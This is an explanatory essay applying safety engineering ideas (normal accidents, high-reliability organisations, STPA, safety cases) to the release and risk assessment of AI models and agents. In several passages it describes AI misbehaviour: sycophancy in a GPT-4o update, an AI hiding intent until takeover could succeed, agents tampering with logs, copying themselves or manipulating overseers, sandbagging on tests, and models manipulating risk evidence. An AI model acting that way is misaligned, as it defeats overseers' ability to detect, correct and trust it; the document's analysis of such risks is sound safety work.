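Most of these practices also apply to a hosted AI model, which runs on computers its developer controls. The developer can offer a new version to a few users first, restore the old one, add a filter or cut off an account. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update made the model flatter users excessively. Engineers can also borrow from chaos engineering by switching off one filter in a test environment and checking whether the other safeguards catch planted harmful requests.

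Staged release is less effective against rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a first stage of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. A staged release would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault almost immediately, but a model's worst behaviour may appear only after the model has reached everyone. Restoring the old model also does not recover records that an agent has deleted or recall emails it has sent.

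Weights are the numerical settings that make up a trained model. Once a developer lets anyone download them, it cannot take back the copies or make people install a correction. Users can remove the filters around the model and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can release weights in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, starting with the smallest version and publishing the largest nine months later, but it cannot undo any stage. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, much as Kletz wanted chemical companies to avoid storing poisons, although users may be able to add it back.

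Downloading a model's weights offers some protection against an outage like CrowdStrike's, because the copy does not change until its owner changes it. A hospital that runs its own copy can help avoid accidents by testing new versions with a few staff, keeping the old version ready and limiting what the model can do. But someone who downloads the same weights to write malicious software can skip these precautions, so the developer has to deal with that danger before publishing the weights.

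## Can catastrophes be foreseen, or must designers learn from failures?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to foresee the dangers. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies have dangers nobody can foresee well enough, and that adding safeguards can make matters worse. His opponents point to organisations that have run dangerous technologies for decades with hardly any accidents.

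### Perrow's argument

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on his theory, he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen the problem afresh.

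He blamed two properties of the plant. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can disrupt the other even though they look separate. The second, *tight coupling*, means that steps must follow quickly in a fixed order, with no slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

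| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex** | Nuclear plant | University |
| **Simple (Perrow says "linear")** | Dam | Assembly line |

In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine in a way nobody predicted and then spread too fast for anyone to work out what is happening. Perrow called this a *system accident* or *normal accident*. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the design, even if they are very rare. A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but engineers can understand how it happens. Although universities are full of surprises, a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

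Extra safeguards add parts and connections, which create new ways for failures to combine. They can also hide a common-cause failure, or encourage people to take more risks because they trust the backup. Better management may not help either. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult. If the system is also complex, its operators need to be able to decide for themselves, because only they can make sense of odd events on the spot. Perrow doubted that an organisation could both centralise control and give operators this freedom. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could do the most damage.

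Normal accident theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow did not count *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because each involved large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its vague definitions make it hard to tell which ones.

### Organisations that rarely fail

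A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what it called high-reliability organisations in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) described three: the American air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three seemed to run hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology, yet they failed far less often than theories of organisations predicted.

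The Berkeley group credited staff who looked constantly for signs of trouble, leaders who put safety first, and the use of more than one person to check important tasks. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the most junior sailor can abort a landing. This way of working was also the group's answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Haavik (2021) explains in *Debates and politics in safety science* that leaders decide the goals and rules centrally so that people on the spot can safely make decisions.

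Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these organisations were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that they have time to correct mistakes. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. Aborting a landing at sea almost always makes things safer because there is little other traffic, so the sailor who does it mostly doesn't need to know about the rest of the system. Pilots at busy airports do need to know, because some who aborted landings have come close to hitting aircraft that were taking off from a crossing runway.

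The organisations also understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes to aircraft carriers in nearly 75 years. An AI developer that releases several models a year, none of which it fully understands, could copy a carrier crew's practices and still lack the conditions that helped those practices work.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

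The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the military had money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. But he found many near misses.

Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, signalling that war might have begun. Pilots were heading for their aircraft when an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack. The operators reported a real attack,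 and officials worked out what had happened only after no bomb went off.

*Limits of safety*, Sagan's summary of his research, gives three reasons why such organisations cannot become perfectly safe. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads trouble, and people's loyalty to their own part of the organisation stops them learning from near misses. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) gives an example of divided interests. In the 1970s, weapons scientists wanted to fit more safety devices to warheads, but the Air Force resisted, preferring to spend the money on new weapons.

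Sagan did not think the people in charge of nuclear weapons were incompetent. He concluded that they had "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He wanted those who believed the weapons could stay safe indefinitely to prove it, instead of pointing to the lack of a disaster.

### What would prove either theory wrong?

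A long record without a catastrophe cannot refute Perrow, because he expected catastrophes to be rare. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 1 per cent each year, there would be about a 62 per cent chance of none in the 48 years from 1945 to Sagan's book, but only a 37 per cent chance of none in the next hundred years.

A single disaster cannot refute the optimists either, because they can reply that the organisation had lost its good habits. Leveson and colleagues complain that both sides can claim the same evidence. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, while a falling number of crashes seems to support his opponents.

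Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had accidents. He suggested a fairer test, with stricter definitions and systems he had not already studied. If people rated those systems without knowing their accident records, and the complex, tightly coupled ones had no more system accidents than the rest, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

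Leveson and colleagues object that airliners and nuclear weapons are high on Perrow's chart but have few accidents, while mining is low on it and has always been dangerous. This partly misses his point, since he blamed most mining accidents on single failures that people could have prevented. But it does show that his chart is a poor guide to how dangerous an industry is overall.

A fair test of the Berkeley theory would compare similar organisations with and without the recommended habits. If both groups had similar numbers of accidents and near misses, the habits would not explain the good records. The original project could not test this because the researchers had decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable (Bourrier 2011).

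Sagan's method was to ask what had kept each near miss from becoming a disaster. A planned safeguard would support the optimists, and luck would support Perrow, but it is often debatable which one was responsible. In 1961 a bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and according to Borrie, a single low-voltage switch prevented one of them from detonating after every other safety device had failed. An optimist can say that the last safeguard worked as intended, while Perrow could say that the designers had expected far more protection than one switch. Human interventions are also hard to classify. An officer who refuses to believe a false alarm may be a lucky exception or the kind of alert expert that the Berkeley group recommended.

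The two camps agree more about design than about prediction. Perrow accepted that engineers could make many systems simpler and more loosely coupled, and said that air traffic control had become safer in this way. Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow put too much weight on the failings of backup equipment, because designers can often remove a hazard without adding equipment. Neither theory includes guidance for a useful technology that nobody yet knows how to simplify.

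### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people should rely less on foresight, which he called *anticipation*, and more on their ability to recover, which he called *resilience*. Banning a drug that might be harmful is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

Days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) argued in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, that people cannot learn without making mistakes. Possible dangers are endless compared with those that have occurred, so anyone who must prove a new technology harmless has to rule out one possibility after another. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Money spent on preventing imaginary disasters also can't be used to deal with real ones. He wanted the country to have a variety of energy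 sources so that it could cope if any one failed, and he said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate.

Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. If either was missing, precautions might do more harm than good. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, Wildavsky requires even more, since people must know what to do, when, how and how much, and must then do it.

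Short raises two good objections to Wildavsky, who concluded that new technology does more good than harm because societies had become safer while they kept introducing new hazards. First, some of that safety came from governments that monitored public health and found hazards early, which is anticipation. Second, Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society, but people who suffer from somebody else's experiment may not care that others learned from it.

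Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, say that where the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

Designers can also learn from an error only if someone notices it, finds its cause and draws a lesson that still applies when the stakes are higher. The company behind the Therac-25 survived the machine's first overdoses but learned little from them because it did not find their cause. If Sagan is right that organisations often bury their near misses, people learn nothing from many survivable failures.

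In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman suggests as a rule of thumb that designers should anticipate failures when a technology is familiar and its failures are not catastrophic, and build up the ability to recover when it is unfamiliar. The hardest case is an unfamiliar technology whose failures could be irreversible, because both foresight and recovery are unreliable.

### Gradual release and the second try

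Many people in AI think advanced systems are such a case, but they disagree about what to do. OpenAI favours *iterative deployment*, releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it wanted to avoid situations where developers have only one chance to get things right. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said it had once expected a sudden leap to human-level AI but now expected a continuous series of systems. It therefore thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

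Use can reveal failures that testing misses, as it did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI had tested the update but had no test specifically for flattery, and users noticed the problem within days. The failure met Wildavsky's condition because it was survivable, easy to see and informative.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that engineers normally learn from failures, but argue that nobody would be left to learn if an AI became able to overpower humanity and tried to. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers must get right before it is out of reach. They want governments to stop the development of AI that could overpower humanity.

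Their argument applies even if AI abilities grow gradually, just as water behind a dam can rise steadily for months before it one day goes over the top. A weak AI that tried to seize control would fail, so it might have no reason to try, and its good behaviour would reveal little about what it would do with a real chance of success. Developers would then be relying on lessons from systems too weak to succeed.

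Supporters of gradual release can reply that smaller steps reduce the difference between one model and the next. If a model only slightly weaker than the dangerous one already shows bad intentions, developers may catch them in time. This is plausible if the model makes clumsy attempts, but much less so if it can tell when an attempt would fail. Supporters can also say that nobody learns from a pause how a stronger system would behave. But Wildavsky's defence of trial and error was about societies that would survive the error, so it cannot justify taking a real chance of extinction. Gradual release works best for finding ordinary failures, such as flattery or bad advice. Developers may become more confident the longer they go without a disaster, but a clean record with weaker systems is little evidence about a system that could succeed in an attempt.

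### Can safeguards make the final failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use the worry about a last, irreversible failure to argue against safeguards. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she will only break a few bones.

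They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* With safeguards, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
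4. *Common decency.* If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that developers should not add the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage requires no precision. Using AI to improve the safeguards may not help for long. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the later this happened, the more harm it would do.

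Supporters of *mitigation* challenge the second premise. They accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that nobody can undo a death. But handles fixed to the rock would both make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, and they concede that these could be a great idea even if she climbs higher with them.

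*Holists* say that the first failure is not all that matters. One holist argument compares AI to a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but it is still obviously right. Other holists expect people to learn from a serious failure, or expect AI's benefits to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if a climber is right to refuse chalk on one climb, refusing it is right on every climb. They also say that the village example assumes too much certainty about the later attacks, and that making AI look safe could attract money and bring the final disaster sooner.

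Cappelen and colleagues say that holists reject the comparison premise, but that premise holds in the village example, where the first attack is bigger after somebody saves the village. The example counts against the second premise, because a bigger first disaster goes with a better outcome overall.

The argument depends mostly on that second premise, under which the whole future is judged by the first failure. This makes sense for the climber only because a short fall ends her climb. An early AI disaster would not undo the technology, because the models and the knowledge of how to build them would still exist. The early disaster therefore helps only if it makes a later one less likely.

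An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an early failure kills 10,000 people unless a safeguard prevents it, and a later failure would kill a million. The table shows the expected number of deaths.

| Chance that the later disaster follows an early one | No safeguard | Safeguard that only prevents the early failure | Safeguard that also halves the chance of the later disaster |
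|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 510,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 100% | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

If an early disaster always frightens people into preventing the later one, having no safeguard is best, even compared with a safeguard that works half the time. If the early disaster never has that effect, both safeguards save lives, even though one of them leaves the later disaster certain. Certainty about failure matters mainly when an early disaster sometimes, but not always, leads people to prevent the later one.

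Like Wildavsky's, this argument against safeguards depends on people learning from a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues have little reason to be confident that they would. In a footnote, they call it "somewhat naive" to expect that a severe first failure would end all climbing forever. If so, it is hard to see why a milder failure would discourage climbing enough to outweigh the deaths it caused.

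The comparison premise also fails for some safeguards. A limit on a system's power does not help anyone climb higher, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible policies. Their argument is more useful for judging one safeguard at a time. A filter that hides a model's bad behaviour, and so persuades investors to pay for a stronger model with the same fault, works like chalk. Removing an agent's permission to delete records is closer to a handle, because it limits the damage whenever the agent fails.

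## How do AI developers look for catastrophic failures in their own systems?

Frontier AI developers usually start with a short list of catastrophes and test whether a new model could help cause one. Their policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. FMEA starts with a part and STPA starts with a loss, but a developer using thresholds starts with what the model can do.

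### What the companies' policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. It has four thresholds, one of which concerns *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Some of the planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Existing types of chemical or biological weapon | It could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters, checks on who gets wider access, protection against theft of the weights |
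| New types of chemical or biological weapon | It could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need | Similar protection for more uses, advice to governments on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Monitoring, published assessments of the model's abilities and tendencies |
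| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI is plausibly helping to double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, security research, outside review |

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how it chose its list of dangers, what its tests found, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not specify which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give that much detail. Anthropic also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. Until February 2026, it had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account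 by the AI governance research group GovAI.

The research threshold has been the hardest to judge. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined the company's internal evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

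On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold partly concerns how fast the whole company is progressing, which no test of a single model can measure.

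OpenAI also uses thresholds. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each: "High", for abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", for abilities that could open new ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not yet having specified how it would respond to a Critical ability.

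OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring that a danger be measurable makes sense because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but a hazard analyst would keep a serious danger on the list even if nobody could measure it. OpenAI puts some dangers that fail its criteria into a separate group for further research. These include models deliberately doing badly on tests and models undermining safeguards, and either behavior could make the results for the tracked dangers misleading.

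### What the law requires

GovAI notes that policies like these became a basis for legislation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. They must also assess the risks of models they use only internally and send the state regular summaries. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and tests.

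SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But the incident counts only if the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If an agent with full permission to manage hospital records deleted them by mistake and 60 patients died, the accident would seem to fall outside the definition.

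In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to look for others, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. Under the code, they should consider the model's tendencies, the tools it can use and how closely people oversee it, as well as its abilities. The code is closer to hazard analysis than SB 53 is, although it does not require an established method such as STPA.

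### What a test of ability leaves out

The table compares the steps of STPA with what developers usually do under their policies.

| Step in STPA | Usual equivalent for a frontier model | What developers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the losses and hazards | Name a few catastrophes and the abilities that could lead to them | Disasters that need no unusual ability |
| Draw who controls what, and what feedback they receive | Describe monitoring and approval, usually without mapping the whole system | A team that gets no warning or has no power to act |
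| Work out when each command would be unsafe | Test the model's abilities and behaviour | A command that is harmless in the test but dangerous where a customer uses it |
| Work out why that might happen, and change the design | Add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold | Dangers from models below the threshold |

A fairly weak model can destroy a hospital's records if it has permission to delete them and the backups do not work. Testing the model would not reveal either problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each component may seem to have worked, so testing them separately would not expose the danger.

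Connecting several agents creates more ways for a system to fail. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a collection of safe agents may not be a safe system. They describe a company whose personnel agent handles new staff while other agents arrange their computer access and pay. One agent's mistake can spread to the others, and agents built on similar models may all accept it. Testing any one agent alone would miss this common-cause failure.

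Capability tests still save a great deal of work. If a model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, its developer does not have to analyse every way someone might ask for it. But the tests save less work as models improve and developers can rule out fewer dangers.

Anthropic's policy also covers more than a model's abilities. Its misalignment threshold depends on how much people rely on a model and what the model can access, so it resembles a hazard in STPA. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) examines specific pathways to harm and describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. One of the report's main claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which no method of hazard analysis can prove.

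### Adapting the older methods

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI and called the result PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They developed it by analysing three systems:

- a Dutch program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection
- a Canadian system that learns how much insulin a person with diabetes needs and injects it automatically
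- image generators that artists use to plan videos

Rismani did the analyses, and the other two reviewed them. For the sepsis program, she relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with its developers. She met two researchers monthly for eight months to discuss the insulin system. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

Most of STPA worked without much change, but the AI's place in the diagram of who controls what was not always fixed. The sepsis alert is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is partly controlling the doctors. An audit of the program alone could find its accuracy acceptable even though a doctor who misunderstood an alert might misdiagnose a baby.

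PHASE also covers the loss of things such as privacy and creativity, and what happens when retraining or a new use makes an old safeguard inadequate. Rismani and colleagues found that feedback between teams was missing in all three cases. For example, people who build a model often use data that another group collected years earlier, and have no routine way to tell that group about problems.

The study shows that STPA can describe AI systems, including the organisations around them. Nobody applied another method to the same three systems, so the study does not show that PHASE finds more dangers than other methods. None of the systems was an AI agent.

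The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by Leveson, applies similar ideas to the loss of human control over AI. It was written by someone who worked on this problem at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. It describes a chain of control that runs from society through company leaders, developers and monitoring systems to the AI agent. At each level, an analyst asks whether those in charge can see what is happening, understand it, decide well and act.

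A capable AI agent could tamper with logs, copy itself to computers that nobody monitors, or manipulate the people overseeing it. Most engineered systems do not try to change their controllers. An aircraft engine can send a false reading, but it cannot do so on purpose. Even without bad intent, AI that replaces researchers leaves fewer people to notice and report problems. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a series of breaches, each of which can make the next easier. This gives analysts more places to look for early signs, but the essay does not estimate how likely any breach is.

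Pan and colleagues propose an AI version of FMEA. They divide failures into four levels: technical parts, the agent's cycle of planning and acting, its behavior, and the wider network and its management. For each failure mode, they list likely causes, warning signs and controls. For example, an agent may take an unsafe action because its instructions are ambiguous or it has too many permissions. A warning sign would be the agent trying to delete something outside its task, and a separate program that checks every action could block the deletion.

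One paper points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that random tests may rarely produce the conditions that cause the catastrophic ones. It recommends creating these conditions deliberately by corrupting an agent's memory, hiding malicious instructions in its reading material or making its tools fail. But the paper's summary table has no column for severity, so it doesn't distinguish a slow tool from an agent that escapes from a test and attacks real computers. The three worked cases also concern self-driving cars, an image classifier and errors in perception, so the method still needs to be tested on the agents it is meant for.

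### What a catalogue of agent failures shows

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) catalogues failures in AI agents. It draws on 397 records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss faults.

The GitHub search produced about 7,000 results. Li and colleagues removed duplicates, unrelated software faults and reports with too little detail, which left 995 discussions and proposed code changes. An AI model split these into steps, and people checked the divisions. Only 467 of the 995 contained a suitable failure, but many of those contained several.

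A software engineer labelled each failure by its type, its source, the stage of the task and the ability involved, with an AI model as a second reviewer. Another person then independently labelled 230 of the records. Agreement between the two people ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The final catalogue has 65 types of failure.

| Failure | Share of literature records | Share of GitHub records |
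|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The most common problems on GitHub are therefore practical ones, such as a service changing without warning or an agent sending it the wrong information. The agent was the main cause of about 52 per cent of the GitHub failures, and outside conditions were the main cause of most of the rest. A developer who tested only the model would miss many of these failures.

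Li and colleagues warn that these shares do not show how often each failure happens in real use. Programmers are more likely to report a crash than a bad decision that nobody noticed. The catalogue also does not count the tasks that the agents completed without trouble. Pan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose makers report both how often a car leaves automatic mode and how far it has driven. Without the mileage, a company that tested more would look less reliable.

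Rare catastrophes are even harder to study this way. If one agent failure in 10,000 were catastrophic, a random sample of 1,196 failures would have only about an 11 per cent chance of including one, and GitHub reports are not a random sample. The four labels also don't record severity, so they wouldn't distinguish a catastrophic failure from any other of the same type.

Li and colleagues checked their catalogue against 69 failures from later papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. This suggests the catalogue covers the failures researchers write about, but their papers cannot include types of failure that have never happened or that an agent has successfully hidden.

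The catalogue may still help analysts imagine a catastrophe, since failures that are mostly familiar can combine into a disaster, as they did at Three Mile Island. An analyst could ask what would happen in a hospital or a power network if two common agent failures occurred together, such as a tool returning old data and an agent repeatedly retrying.

### Using AI to do the analysis

Developers can also ask an AI model to list a system's dangers. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several tests of this. In one, by Diemert and Weber, 64 per cent of a model's answers contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA. In a third, four models used a hazard analysis method from the chemical industry, and only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios made sense. These tests used older models, and current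 ones would probably do better.

Siddique worries most about how an AI's list of dangers affects its reader. An engineer who starts with a plausible list may spend most of the time checking it, look mainly for similar dangers, and doubt any idea that is not on it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the work. Siddique calls this narrowing of human thought the *competence shadow*.

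He estimates its effect with a simple model in which an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the dangers and an AI finds 65 per cent.

| Way of working | Share of dangers found |
|---|---|
| The AI makes a list and the engineer reviews it | 68% |
| The engineer does the analysis and the AI only helps with formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
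| The engineer makes a list and the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The result for the first row is so low because the reviewer finds few of the dangers that the AI missed. Siddique assumes that the AI's list narrows the reviewer's ideas to 80 per cent of their usual range, leaves 30 per cent of the effort for new ideas, and makes the reviewer drop 30 per cent of the dangers that the AI did not list. He also assumes that managers cut the available time by 40 per cent:

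0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.09

The reviewer therefore finds only 9 per cent of the dangers that the AI missed, instead of 85 per cent.

Siddique chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison also favours starting with the engineer, because only the calculation for starting with the AI includes the 40 per cent cut in time. With the same cut, starting with the engineer would find about 67 per cent, slightly less than starting with the AI. The model therefore supports protecting engineers' time at least as strongly as it supports letting them go first.

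A better AI would change the result too. By Siddique's formula, starting with the AI would match the engineer working alone once the AI could find about 84 per cent of the dangers by itself. (He gives the figure as 74 per cent, which appears to be an arithmetic error.)

The best evidence that help from AI can make skilled people's work worse comes from a 2023 field experiment with 758 management consultants, which Siddique cites. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. The consultants were not looking for hazards, however.

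Working separately also lets teams use the overlap between their two lists to estimate how many dangers both missed. This estimate works only if neither team has seen the other's list, so it isn't valid when an engineer starts from the AI's list.

AI is easier to trust with searches whose results people can test. Anthropic built an automated system to look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of having the system find at least as much as all the participants in its public reward programme. People can check each jailbreak by trying it, but they have no similar test for whether a list of dangers is complete.

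Assessing the risks of AI is even harder when an AI helps to do it. In Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the misalignment assessment. A model may share its developers' blind spots, and a misaligned one would have a reason to hide evidence. At the research threshold, where AI may do much of the work behind a risk assessment, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

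## Can anyone show before release that an AI system is safe enough?

After searching for dangerous failures, a developer still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, and convince others that the decision is sound. Many industries use a *safety case* for this, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces later adopted them.

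Two papers proposed safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers could use them to decide whether to release a model, and regulators to check whether developers had met their obligations. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divided the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try even if it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to use the fourth type, which relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust.

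### Claim, argument, evidence and context

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records. The table shows one branch of the agent's safety case, with a doubt a reviewer might raise about each part.

| Part | Example | A reviewer's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: what the hospital says is true | The agent will not permanently destroy a patient's record | The agent's account may also be able to overwrite the backups |
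| Context: where the claim applies | This hospital and this version of the model | The supplier may replace the model next month |
| Argument: why the evidence supports the claim | Staff can restore any record the agent damages, because the hospital keeps nightly backups for 30 days | Nobody may notice a bad merge until the last good backup has gone |
| Evidence: the facts behind the argument | Staff restored a test database last month | The test database was much smaller than the real one |

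Safety engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*, because the claim fails if the doubt is justified. The hospital can answer a defeater with new evidence, for example by restoring the full database. It can also change the system, perhaps by keeping backups for a year, or make a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want a case to be "indefeasible", which means that no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision. Reviewers have to judge when a case has reached that point, because no list of doubts can be complete, just as no list of hazards can.

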